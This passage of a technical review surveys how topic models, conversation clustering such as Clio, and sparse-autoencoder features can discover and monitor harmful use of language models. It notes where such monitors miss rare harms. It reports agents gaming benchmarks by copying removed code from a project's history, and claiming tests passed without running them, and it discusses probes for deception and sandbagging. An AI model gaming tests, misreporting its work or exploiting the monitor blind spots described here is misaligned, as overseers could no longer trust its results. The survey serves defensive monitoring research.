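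On the journal abstracts, hierarchical LDA predicted the words of new documents better than ordinary LDA with a similar number of topics, about 140. Blei and colleagues expect ordinary LDA to do better with many more topics, because it lets each document combine topics freely.

The method is attractive for finding unlisted behaviours because it can add new branches, so an unfamiliar kind of conversation can get its own topic. However, the rule makes a new branch less likely as the collection grows. With $\gamma$ at 1, the probability of a new branch at the root is about one in a million after a million documents. A single odd conversation will therefore usually join an existing topic unless its words fit all of them very badly.

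### Topics made of latents

Word counts ignore context, but latents can capture some of it. In *Model Directions, Not Words*, Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2025) built what they call mechanistic topic models. They ran Gemma 2 9B on each document and counted the tokens on which each of about 16,000 latents was strongly active. They then fitted LDA and two other topic models to these counts instead of word counts.

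GPT-4.1 compared the results by choosing which topics better described a document. The models based on latents beat the word-based models in 42 of 48 comparisons, and human rankings on two of the eight datasets were similar to GPT-4.1's. On Wikipedia articles, more than 70% of the LDA topics based on latents resembled a word-based topic, but on poems and short Reddit comments hardly any did. For a poem by Phillis Wheatley about being brought from Africa to America, both versions of LDA found the religious theme, but only the one based on latents found race and history.

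The counting rule could hide parent concepts, though. A latent counts as strongly active only if its strength exceeds the 80th percentile of its non-zero strengths. Partial absorption weakens a parent latent when its child is present, which could push the parent below this threshold. A fraud latent might therefore go uncounted in documents about phishing.

A reviewer also has to understand what each topic is about. In *Beyond Top Words*, Joh and Yu (2026) found a trade-off between grouping documents well and labelling latents reliably. They trained autoencoders on embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. One language model labelled each latent, and another used the label to predict which documents would activate it. On newsgroup posts, raising the number of active latents per document from 8 to 32 increased the F1 score for the match between the topics and the posts' true categories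 from 0.56 to 0.66. But the share of latents whose labels passed this prediction test fell from 35% to 14%. Joh and Yu therefore use all the latents to form topics and only the well-labelled ones to describe them.

### Autoencoders as topic models

Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models*, go further and derive the autoencoder's training formula from a topic model. In their model, a document's embedding is the sum of many contributions plus random noise. Each contribution comes from one topic and has a direction and a strength. They make three assumptions:

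- The contributions are very many and very small, but their total strength is finite.
- All contributions from one topic point in the same direction.
- Given the document's mixture of topics, the total strengths of different topics are independent.

Let $D$ be the embedding, $W$ the matrix of topic directions and $a$ the list of total strengths. The most probable strengths are then the ones that minimise

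$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|D - Wa\|_2^2 + \beta \|a\|_1, \qquad a \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise and a larger $\beta$ makes high total strengths less probable. Multiplying by $2\sigma^2$ gives the basic training formula for sparse autoencoders, with a sparsity weight of $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. On this view, latents are themes that combine to explain a document, and the sparsity penalty expresses a prior belief that their total strength is low.

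The match is looser than it looks from the formula, because one step of the derivation needs a parameter for the total strength to be large and the last step sets it to 1. The independence assumption is a bigger problem for hierarchies, because phishing never occurs without fraud. Absorption arises from this kind of dependence, so the derivation does not cover the case that matters most here. Girrbach and Akata leave hierarchical topic models to future work.

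An autoencoder has thousands of latents, too many for a readable list of topics, so the researchers merge similar ones. They first estimate which words tend to appear in documents that activate each latent, and average the vectors of those words. They then group latents with similar averages using k-means, which places a chosen number of centres, assigns each latent to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its latents, and repeats the last two steps. Changing the number of topics doesn't require retraining the autoencoder.

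The merged topics were easier to interpret than those of eight other topic models. In one test, a language model had to pick out the one word in a set of six that did not belong, which guessing would get right 17% of the time. Averaged over five collections of text, the model succeeded 54% of the time with 50 merged topics, compared with 45% for the next best method. With 500 topics, the figures were 40% and 32%.

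However, merging produces coarser groups rather than true nesting. K-means groups latents with similar words, so latents for fraud, phishing and a bank's security advice could end up as equals in one topic. The procedure doesn't check whether one latent covers another. Runs with 50 and 500 topics are also separate, so one of the 500 topics can overlap with several of the 50. Merging the 500 topics again would give a tree of groups, but the fraud latent would still not be the parent of the phishing latent.

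Mechanistic topic models and Joh and Yu's method also produce flat topics. Running hierarchical LDA on counts of latents could produce a tree, though each document would again have only one path through it.

### Clio and its successors

The systems that companies have described for grouping real conversations start from text summaries rather than activations or latents. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the one that Anthropic uses for conversations with its model Claude. It has five steps:

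1. A language model summarises an aspect of each conversation, such as what the user asked for.
2. Another model turns the summaries into embeddings, and k-means groups them into as many as several thousand clusters.
3. A language model reads a sample of summaries from each cluster and writes a title and description.
4. K-means and a language model group the clusters under broader headings, over several levels.
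5. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree, and can colour it by language, growth or level of concern.

The hierarchy describes what people talk about with Claude. It is not evidence of how Claude represents concepts, because Clio does not use Claude's activations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations they had generated with known topics. Clio placed 94% in the correct broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This is a good result for common topics, but it doesn't show whether Clio finds rare topics or places narrow clusters correctly at every level.

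Anthropic has used Clio to find real misuse. One large cluster contained requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together to produce spam. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt for sexually explicit role-play. Anthropic also used Clio to find accounts that were reselling access to Claude. In each case, staff investigated the accounts before removing them.

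Anthropic also used the clusters to check its automatic safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two correlated fairly well (0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers were often wrong. They mistakenly flagged advice on job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and they caught only 31% of the conversations in a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes. These findings depend on Claude's ratings, which the researchers treated as correct.

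Clio is still in use, and *Human-AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026) applies it to 250,000 conversations. Its successors have mostly tried to improve privacy. *Urania* (2025) describes a version with formal privacy guarantees that sorts about 4,000 summaries into roughly 70 broad topics, assigning each summary to the topic whose name has the nearest embedding. In one example, this method misfiled the profile of a chemical company under "Broad AI Applications, Ethics, and General Knowledge", where someone searching for chemical risks is unlikely to look. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from Clio, leaves out the hierarchy because the hierarchy mainly serves to improve the interface.

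*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the tree from the top down without embeddings. A language model extracts a summary and keywords from each document, proposes topics from the most common keywords, and assigns each document to a topic or to none. It then repeats the last two steps within each group, so every document in a subtopic also belongs to the topic above it. Language models matched documents to these topic descriptions more accurately than to Urania's, although processing a dataset of about a million short texts cost roughly $175 instead of $40. The private version removes rare keywords, which protects individuals but makes a rare harm less likely to get its own topic.

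### How a rare harm disappears

Grouping conversations catches different harms from flagging them one at a time. The search-engine spam was visible only as a pattern across accounts, so a monitor that judged each conversation by itself would have missed it. A single request for help with a serious crime can be flagged on its own but doesn't form a pattern. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding isolated cases of extreme misuse.

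Suppose Clio sorts a million conversations into 1,000 clusters of equal size, and ten of them are requests for fake bank emails. Their summaries resemble those of ordinary office requests, so all ten join a cluster about writing business emails and make up 1% of it. K-means is unlikely to give them their own cluster, because it places centres to reduce the total squared distance between items and their nearest centre. A centre for these requests would reduce that distance for only ten conversations, while another centre in a crowded area would reduce it for hundreds.

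If a cluster of 1,000 conversations contains ten harmful ones, its label is unlikely to mention them. If a language model writes the label after reading 50 of the 1,000 summaries, there is a 60% chance that the sample contains none of the ten. Even if it contains one, the label should describe what most of the conversations have in common. The harmful conversations also barely raise the cluster's average concern rating. If they are rated 5 and the rest are rated 1, the average is 1.04. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters below 1.75 off their chart of classifier errors to keep it readable.

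More clusters would help, but someone would have to review them. A reviewer who starts at the top of the tree sees a heading such as "business writing" and has no reason to open it. Privacy rules can also remove small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Anthropic waives its own minimum cluster size for safety investigations.

New behaviours can go unnoticed if the hierarchy is out of date. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that clusters the individual steps of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks using tools. In its simplest mode, the system adds each new step to the nearest existing cluster, so an unfamiliar behaviour would end up under an old label, a risk Dar acknowledges. Other modes can leave a step unassigned if it fits no category, which at least keeps it separate.

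### Comparing groups

Comparing two groups can reveal a behaviour that is too rare to stand out in either. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, summarise each action of an agent, embed the summaries and plot them on a two-dimensional map. For each group, such as all the actions of one model, they estimate how densely its actions fill each part of the map and subtract the average density of the other groups. A person then examines the areas where one group's actions are unusually common.

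This exposed a flaw in Commit0, a test in which agents have to rewrite code that has been deleted from a project. The original code was still in the project's history, and some agents copied it. After the organisers fixed this, one model's score fell from 50% to 19%. In another test, only 2% of a model's actions were suspicious, but they formed a clear cluster on the map.

The researchers also measured how many actions a reviewer would have to examine to find the first confirmed case of cheating. The table gives averages over ten runs.

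| Test | Hodoscope | Comparing ready-made clusters | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench | 4 | 20 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 87 | 29 |

ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, and SWE-bench consists of known software faults for agents to fix. On SWE-bench, comparing ready-made clusters worked less well than choosing actions at random, so comparing groups is not enough by itself. Hodoscope also needs a group in which the behaviour is less common, because the densities cancel out if every model cheats equally often. A rate of 2% is also far higher than ten conversations in a million.

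### Discovery and detection

Peng and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. A developer who wants to detect phishing can train a probe or prompt a language model. An autoencoder produces a list of concepts that nobody has specified, which neither of those methods does. Their main example is a study of news headlines, in which researchers selected latents that predicted how much attention a headline would get and used the latents' labels as hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from topic models or from prompting a language model directly.

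Unreliable latents are also less of a problem for discovery than for detection. A latent that misses a third of the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but researchers can still get from its label the idea that protests attract readers. They can then find all the protest headlines by other means and test the hypothesis.

Later testing will expose false discoveries but not missed ones. If an autoencoder has no latent for a harmful behaviour, it won't produce a hypothesis to test. The autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B often lacked a separate latent for a specific concept, so such misses could be common.

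The headline study also had attention to predict, but there are no labels for a harm that nobody has listed. Comparing groups is one way to search without such labels, and Peng and colleagues describe studies that use latents to find differences between versions of a model. But Clio and Hodoscope discovered unlisted misuse from text summaries, without an autoencoder. Latents could do better where a summary leaves out the important detail, such as when it describes a fake bank email as a business email. Testing this would require searching for the same hidden misuse with both methods, which none of these studies did.

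The evidence for the broader distinction between discovery and detection is stronger. When Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent looking up a solution in a project's history, its response described the lookup as "a routine investigation step". The model identified the problem only after it was given a report about it. Weaker judges got better at separating cheating from honest work when their instructions included examples that Hodoscope had found. Their AUC, the probability that a judge ranks a random bad case above a random harmless one, rose by up to 6.5 percentage points.

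*TraceDance* (2026) describes a similar way of turning discovered behaviours into detection tests, on a larger scale. Language models searched 20,000 real sessions with two AI agents, Claude Code and OpenClaw, for undesirable behaviour and grouped similar findings. The researchers then built detection tests for 28 of the behaviours that recurred, such as claiming that software had passed its tests without running any. Because they kept only recurring behaviours, they would have left out a harm that happened only once.

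## How general and specific harm are represented

Language models represent requests for different kinds of harm in similar ways, which suggests that they have something like a general concept of harm. They also represent information about particular kinds of harm, such as hate speech, that the general concept doesn't include. There is much less evidence that they represent the specific concepts as types of the general one, in the way that phishing is a type of fraud.

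### Fifty-five probes and one shared direction

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B to detect 55 kinds of harm. These are the subcategories of CatQA, a set of harmful questions divided into 11 categories of five subcategories each. Phishing, for example, is a subcategory of "fraud and deception". Each probe learned to separate ten questions about one subcategory from ten instructions in Alpaca, a collection of mostly harmless requests.

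The probes were about 90% accurate on held-out data, but the dataset was so small that the held-out tenth contained only about two prompts per probe. A harder test used harmful prompts from another collection and school mathematics problems. Using the highest of the 55 scores as an overall harm score gave an average accuracy of 65%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers then asked how many directions they needed to describe all 55 weight vectors. They stacked the vectors into a matrix and computed its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how much of the vectors' length lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The effective rank is

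$$K = \min\left\{ m : \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \sigma_i^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{55} \sigma_i^2} \ge \tau \right\}.$$

With $\tau$ at 0.95, $K$ was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last. One direction therefore accounts for at least 95% of the vectors' total squared length in those layers, so the probes have a lot in common.

However, a low effective rank is compatible with any arrangement of the subcategories. Suppose every vector consists of a shared part of length 5 and a specific part of length 1 at right angles to it. The shared part makes up 25/26, or 96%, of the squared length, so the effective rank is 1 whether the specific parts form 11 families of five similar vectors, as a hierarchy would suggest, or are all unrelated.

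Shah and colleagues tested for such families by grouping the weight vectors with k-means and comparing the groups with CatQA's categories. Their measure, the adjusted Rand index, is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. It averaged 0.0003 across the layers and never exceeded 0.072. Probes from the same category, such as those for phishing and identity theft, were therefore grouped together about as often as chance would predict. This is weak evidence against a hierarchy, because ten prompts give a noisy vector and CatQA's categories are debatable. CatQA lists phishing under "fraud and deception", investment scams under "economic harm" and cybercrime under "illegal activity", although the three are closely related.

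The shared direction may not be purely about harm. Five of the 55 subcategories concern financial advice, such as tax planning and retirement planning. They make up 9% of the vectors, so unless these are unusually short, a direction that covers 95% must at least partly capture some of them. Part of what the probes share could be the difference between CatQA's questions and Alpaca's instructions.

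Maruyama and Pace, in *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, show how serious this problem can be. They followed seven kinds of harm through 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, again using Alpaca as the harmless comparison. Directions from the untrained model, whose weights were random, separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUC of about 0.9, so the words alone must have been enough to tell them apart. When the harmless prompts had the same structure as the harmful ones, the untrained model's directions did little better than chance.

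In the trained model, the directions for violence, drugs, financial crime and other non-violent crime were close together, and the privacy direction was furthest from the rest. But some of this pattern was visible before training, so it partly reflects the vocabulary of the prompts.

One direction also doesn't contain everything the model represents about a kind of harm. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, average accuracy fell only from 90% to 87%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) reports that in a similar test, the harm signal was instead mostly concentrated in the removed direction, although a newly fitted detector still recovered some of it.

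### Harmfulness and refusal

Models sometimes answer harmful requests and refuse harmless ones. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used these mistakes to test whether a model's representation of harm is just its tendency to refuse. They read activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes markers that the chat format adds after the instruction.

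At the end of the instruction, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer were closer to those for other harmful requests. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model answered. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the opposite pattern. The activations therefore mainly reflect harmfulness at the end of the instruction and whether the model will refuse at the end of the prompt.

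The harmfulness direction is the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless instructions at the first position. In Llama 2, Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine of about 0.1 between this direction and the refusal direction, so the two are nearly at right angles.

Zhao and colleagues tested the effects of the harmfulness and refusal directions by giving the model a harmless instruction, such as making a cake, and asking whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

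The second result is hard to interpret because "No" answers this question rather than refusing the request, as a reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary pointed out. If the refusal direction simply favours negative words, the answer would stay "No" however the model judged the request. The first result does not have this problem, and *HARC* (2026) also describes harmfulness and refusal as separable directions.

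Zhao and colleagues also found that harmfulness directions vary more between kinds of risk than refusal directions do. This makes sense because a model can decline very different requests in the same words. A hierarchy of harms is therefore more likely to appear in the activations at the end of the instruction than in those that lead to refusal.

### Subtracting general harm

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, examined what remains of a model's representation of each kind of harm after removing the general part. They studied Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, using CatQA's 11 harm categories.

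The researchers paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one similar in topic and form. For example, they paired a request for a fake invoice scheme against a company's accounts department with a request for a clean invoice process. This reduces the problem with Alpaca, although some pairs still differ in topic, such as growing illegal cannabis and growing tomatoes. The researchers kept only pairs in which the model refused the harmful prompt and answered the harmless one, so their vectors may also contain some refusal. Reading the activations at the end of the instruction should limit this.

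Each category had 100 pairs, and another 100 covered all the categories. The category vector $v_c$ is the average activation for the harmful prompts minus the average for the harmless ones. The general vector $v_g$ comes from the mixed set in the same way. The category residual is

$$\tilde{v}_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g, \qquad \hat{v}_g = \frac{v_g}{\|v_g\|},$$

which subtracts the part of the category vector that lies along general harm. The calculation is separate for each layer.

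Suppose the vector for hate speech is $(2, 1)$ and the vector for fraud is $(2, -1)$. Their average, $(2, 0)$, is the general vector, and the residuals are $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. The formula guarantees that both residuals are at right angles to the general vector, so they provide no evidence for the parent-child geometry that Park, Choe and colleagues proposed. These residuals also sum to zero, and those of the 11 categories should nearly do so, because the general vector is roughly the average of the category vectors. A residual therefore describes how one kind of harm differs from the average kind, which may not be what a child concept adds to its parent.

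The first experiment used Zhao and colleagues' question about whether a harmless request could cause harm. Park, Jeong and colleagues added one residual at a time to the activations for the request and counted how many answers changed to "Certainly". The residuals for hate and adult content had the largest effects in all three models. Those for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy had smaller effects. The other five, including malware and "fraud and deception", had little or no effect, so they seem to represent mainly the topic. Their weak effects are also a partial control, because they show that a disturbance of this size alone doesn't make the model answer "Certainly".

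The second experiment added the residuals to ordinary harmless prompts and counted refusals. The table shows how well each pair of models agreed on the order of the 11 categories, where 1 means the same order.

| Models | Rank correlation: judged harm | Rank correlation: refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

The residuals that make a request seem harmful were largely the same across models, but those that lead to refusal varied more. The adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama.

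Within each model, residuals that raised judged harm also tended to raise refusals, with some exceptions. In Qwen, the hate residual raised the share of requests judged harmful by 60.6 percentage points but caused refusals in only 1.0% of cases. The illegal-activity residual raised judged harm by 5.1 points but caused refusals in 7.1% of cases. These rates amount to one and seven refusals out of about 100 prompts, but the main results held on a second set of 100 prompts.

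### How a perpendicular direction can raise general harm

In the third experiment, Park, Jeong and colleagues added a residual at a single layer and measured how closely activations in later layers aligned with those layers' general harm vectors. Most residuals increased this similarity more than random directions did, even though every residual was perpendicular to general harm at the layer where the researchers added it.

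This is possible because each layer transforms the activation. Suppose one entry of the activation at layer 10 measures general harm and another measures hateful content. If a later layer computes a general harm score as the first entry plus half the second, adding 2 to the second entry leaves the general harm measure at layer 10 unchanged but raises the later score by 1.

More generally, a small change $\delta$ at one layer becomes approximately $J\delta$ at a later layer, where the matrix $J$ describes how the later activation responds to small changes. If $u$ is the general harm vector at the later layer, the change in the score along it is

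$$u \cdot (J\delta) = (J^\top u) \cdot \delta.$$

The later score therefore stays the same only if $\delta$ is perpendicular to $J^\top u$. A change $\delta$ that is perpendicular to the earlier general harm vector can still change the later score, because that vector and $J^\top u$ can point in different directions.

A concept's direction can also rotate from layer to layer. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the self-harm direction rotates substantially between early and late layers. If the general harm direction rotates similarly, a residual could become partly aligned with it at a later layer even if the layers in between left the residual unchanged.

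The experiment shows that category-specific information can contribute to the representation of general harm, but not how much a model relies on this when it processes a real harmful request. The prompts were harmless, and at the highest strength the added vector was 60% as long as the activation.

### Specific features that activate a general one

Researchers have found that features for specific harms similarly activate features for general harm in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model. They used a tool related to the sparse autoencoder that also estimates how strongly each feature affects features in later layers. They traced the inputs to a feature for harmful requests in general and found many features for specific harms, such as one for backdoors in hacking. When a user asks how to make a bomb, features for bombs combine with the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These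 activate features for dangerous weapon requests, which activate the general features for harmful requests.

The links show which features activate which, but not whether the general feature covers the specific ones, as it would in a hierarchy. The features for specific harms are mostly active in ordinary documents, while the general ones are typically active when a user makes a harmful request. A news report about a bombing should activate the bomb feature but not the one for harmful requests. Activation coverage would then be low, so "bomb" would not count as a child of "harmful request". "Request to make a bomb" would be a better candidate, since it combines a dangerous subject with a request for instructions and would be below both in a concept lattice.

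The researchers suggest that the model learns about separate kinds of harm from general text, and that later training as an assistant connects them to a general feature. They found very few refusal features when they extracted features using only general text. The results for Olmo partly fit this account. The similarity of each kind of harm to general harm settled early in training, but privacy and hate speech moved closer to general harm when assistant training began.

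### What a single harm direction can miss

A monitor that scores activations along the general harm vector at one layer ignores the category residuals at that layer. In the earlier example with hate speech and fraud, it would use only the first entry. A veiled hateful request could have a low first entry and a high second one, and the monitor would miss it.

Giving the second entry a positive weight would raise the score for hate speech but lower it for fraud, whose residual points the other way. So a single linear score can't benefit from both residuals, though separate scores for hate speech and fraud could. The same trade-off applies to 11 categories if their residuals roughly cancel out.

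The choice of layer also matters. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) estimated the layer at which the harm signal first appears for different kinds of request. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the average was layer 9 for violence, layer 11 for cyberattacks and layer 19 for social stereotypes. The signal for stereotypes also rose less steadily through the layers, which the paper presents as a sign that one direction is not enough for such diffuse harms.

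Category-specific evidence won't always help. A residual that mainly represents the topic could cause false alarms, as a fraud latent could. If a later layer has already combined the specific evidence with general harm, an ordinary probe there could detect that evidence without a separate score for each category.

### Deception and sabotage by the model itself

These categories all describe what a user asks for. A model can also cause harm while working on a harmless request, for example by hiding a failed test or sabotaging the code it is writing. A direction for harmful requests might not respond to this kind of harm at all.

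Deception seems to have both general and specific components. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes in Gemma 2 9B for 16 types of deception, such as exaggeration, concealment and forgery. For each probe, they compared activations for the same factual statements under an instruction to be honest and an instruction to deceive in a particular way. They then grouped the probes by how similarly they scored a set of responses. The probes for six types, including evasion, forgery and white lies, had an average correlation of 0.85, so they detect much the same thing. The counterfeiting probe was in its own group. As with Shah and colleagues' probes, the correlations show that types share content, but not which types are parents of others.

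The matching probe did better than a generic deception probe on artificial examples of 12 of the 16 types. But only eight probes ranked in the top three for their own type, so the probes are not very specific. They also did poorly on sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. The best probe had an AUC of only 0.66.

These probes were trained on instructed deception. In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) compared this with spontaneous deception, where Llama 3.1 70B deceived because the situation gave it a reason to. The directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine similarity of 0.52, compared with about 0.01 by chance. The general distinction between deception and honesty transferred to spontaneous cases much better than the distinctions between types of deception. Probes for deception in general, trained on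 instructed cases, reached up to 89% accuracy on spontaneous ones, while probes that also classified the type correctly identified only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of omissions.

Good transfer can be misleading, though. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probe may have learned to detect the template instead of deception.

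There is less evidence about sabotage. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) analyses features for "transgressive" actions and the internal representations behind destructive actions. A single direction for all bad behaviour looks unlikely. Some models behave badly in many situations after training on a narrow set of bad examples, and earlier researchers had reported that such models share a misalignment direction. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found that this depends on the examples. The directions from models trained on bad advice were similar to one another but had little similarity to those from models trained on insecure code, and in some layers the two groups pointed partly opposite ways.

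## How a monitor could use a feature hierarchy

A monitor can use links between general and specific latents to decide when to raise an alarm, or only to describe an alarm that another detector has raised. If it uses the links to decide, it could catch harm that a single latent misses, but each added latent can add false alarms. Most rules for combining scores come from biology and image recognition, where researchers often predict labels that form a hierarchy.

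### Four designs

The simplest design is a flat list of latents, each with its own threshold. The monitor measures each latent's strength on a text, such as its highest strength on any token, and compares it with the threshold. It outputs the latents that exceed their thresholds and raises an alarm if there are any. Absorption can leave a fraud latent on the list inactive on some texts about fraud.

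Such gaps are not rare, even in latents with a clear meaning. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) gave a language model texts that activated a latent, had the model write ten similar texts, and counted how many of these activated the latent. In an autoencoder with about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B, 82 of the 1,347 latents with the best interpretability scores activated on at most half of the new texts. Human judges found most of the texts that didn't activate the latent indistinguishable from the originals. The test needs no labels, so a developer could run it on every latent in a list.

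A parent alarm also fires when any linked child does. Giunchiglia and Lukasiewicz (2020), in *Coherent Hierarchical Multi-Label Classification Networks*, use this rule for classifiers, and *GHiML* (2026) describes their method as still a robust standard. The parent's new score is the highest score in its branch:

$$s^*_{\text{parent}} = \max(s_{\text{parent}}, s_{\text{child 1}}, s_{\text{child 2}}, \dots).$$

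Suppose a phishing email scores 0.2 for fraud, 0.9 for phishing and 0.1 for fake invoices, and the threshold is 0.5. The monitor raises the fraud score to 0.9 to match the phishing score, so it reports fraud. The scores need a common scale, because a strength of 5 may be high for one latent and low for another. Notaro, Schubach and colleagues (2017) faced the same problem in *Prediction of Human Phenotype Ontology terms by means of hierarchical ensemble methods* and tried dividing each score by the highest score for its category.

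A parent alarm flags the same texts as a flat list of the same latents with the same thresholds. The hierarchy only helps the developer choose which latents to include and group their alarms under one name.

A weighted sum over a branch can behave differently. The version that Notaro and colleagues use is

$$s^*_{\text{parent}} = w\, s_{\text{parent}} + \frac{1-w}{|\phi|} \sum_{j \in \phi} s^*_j,$$

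where $w$ is the parent's weight and $\phi$ contains only the children that seem to be present, for example those that score higher than the parent. With $w$ at 0.5, the phishing email gets a fraud score of $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.55$, enough for an alarm. Including the fake-invoice score would reduce this to 0.35, even though the absence of a fake invoice is no evidence against fraud.

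This formula is an average, so two weak signs cannot add up to a strong one. If fraud scores 0.3 and phishing 0.4, the result is 0.35. *Hierarchical Ensemble Methods for Protein Function Prediction* (Valentini, 2014) describes a rule that treats the scores as independent probabilities, which gives $1 - 0.7 \times 0.6 = 0.58$. But latents computed from the same activation are unlikely to be independent, so this rule could count the same evidence twice.

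The fourth design reports the most specific category that the evidence supports. In *Hierarchical Selective Classification*, Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv (2024) start with a probability for each of the most specific categories and add these up to get the probabilities of the general ones. They then start at the most likely specific category and move to more general ones until the probability passes a threshold. In their example, a brain scan has a probability of 0.33 for each of three malignant tumours. No single diagnosis is reliable, but "malignant" has a probability of 0.99. A monitor could similarly report "fraud" when it can't tell phishing from a fake invoice.

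To set the threshold, the method finds the lowest value that would give a correct answer on each labelled example, then sorts these values from lowest to highest. For 95% accuracy with 999 examples, it uses the 950th value. Across 1,115 image classifiers, answering with a broader category when the specific one was uncertain reduced a combined measure of errors and lost detail by about 15%, compared with giving no answer. The accuracy guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the labelled examples, which may not hold if people reword requests to avoid the monitor. The method also requires the categories to form a tree, so phishing could have only one parent, and those at the bottom must be mutually exclusive.

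This kind of monitor can also give answers that are too vague. According to *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), the popular practice of measuring error by the distance in the tree between the predicted and true categories favours answers near the top of the tree, even when a more specific one is justified.

### How much recall the children could add

In an invented example, a fraud latent catches 800 of 1,000 harmful inputs, and the children linked to it catch 150 of the remaining 200, raising recall from 80% to 95%. If half of those 150 activated only children whose links were missing, the monitor would catch 875 inputs, and recall would be 87.5%. The other 50 harmful inputs activate none of the relevant latents, so better links would not help the monitor catch them.

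The 150 inputs correspond to what *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) counts as absorption, which is 15% here. Links could add at most this much to recall. An absorption score doesn't measure how often the other latents are active on harmless text.

A developer could instead lower the fraud latent's threshold, which would help with partial absorption. Under full absorption, however, the latent's strength is zero, as it is on most harmless texts, so a threshold low enough to catch the missed cases would also flag those harmless texts.

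### The cost in false alarms

Suppose the fraud latent has fifty children, each with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a harmless input is

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{50} \approx 4.9\%.$$

Suppose the monitor reads 100,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the fraud latent has a false-alarm rate of 1%. Alone, the latent catches 800 harmful requests and flags 990 harmless ones. If the monitor also uses its child latents, it catches 950 harmful requests but flags about 5,770 harmless ones, or about 32 more false alarms for each additional harmful request caught.

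To keep the children's combined rate at 1%, each child would need a rate of

$$1 - (1 - 0.01)^{1/50} \approx 0.02\%,$$

or about one false alarm per 5,000 harmless inputs. Such a low rate is hard to measure, since even 50,000 harmless texts would produce only about ten false alarms per child. The higher thresholds would also reduce recall. If the children then caught only 90 of the 200 missed inputs, recall would be 89% instead of 95%.

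The total also depends on how much the children's errors overlap. The table shows the combined rate for fifty children at 0.1% each.

| Children's false alarms | Combined rate |
|---|---|
| All on the same inputs | 0.1% |
| In ten independent groups of five, with the same errors within each group | 1.0% |
| Independent | 4.9% |
| Never on the same input | 5.0% |

If a monitor checks fifty child features, setting each child's false-positive rate to one-fiftieth of the desired total keeps the combined rate at or below that total, but this is stricter than necessary when errors overlap. A developer can instead measure the combined rate on harmless text and adjust the thresholds together.

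Overlap can also reduce the gain in recall, because child features that are active on the same harmful inputs detect few that the others miss. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) found that several safety latents often covered the same categories of harm, while the most specialised latents covered niches that no other latent did. Removing a latent with many near-duplicates would therefore reduce recall less than removing a specialised one.

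A fair test of these designs would hold the combined false-alarm rate fixed, as Mishra and colleagues did.

### Combining monitors with "or" and "and"

A parent alarm is an "or" combination, since any latent in the branch can trigger it. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) compared "or" and "and" combinations on a grammatical task, not on harmful behaviour. GPT-2 small had to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". One monitor used a latent that was active when a particular name was the answer. The other used a handwritten rule to find the name that appeared only once.

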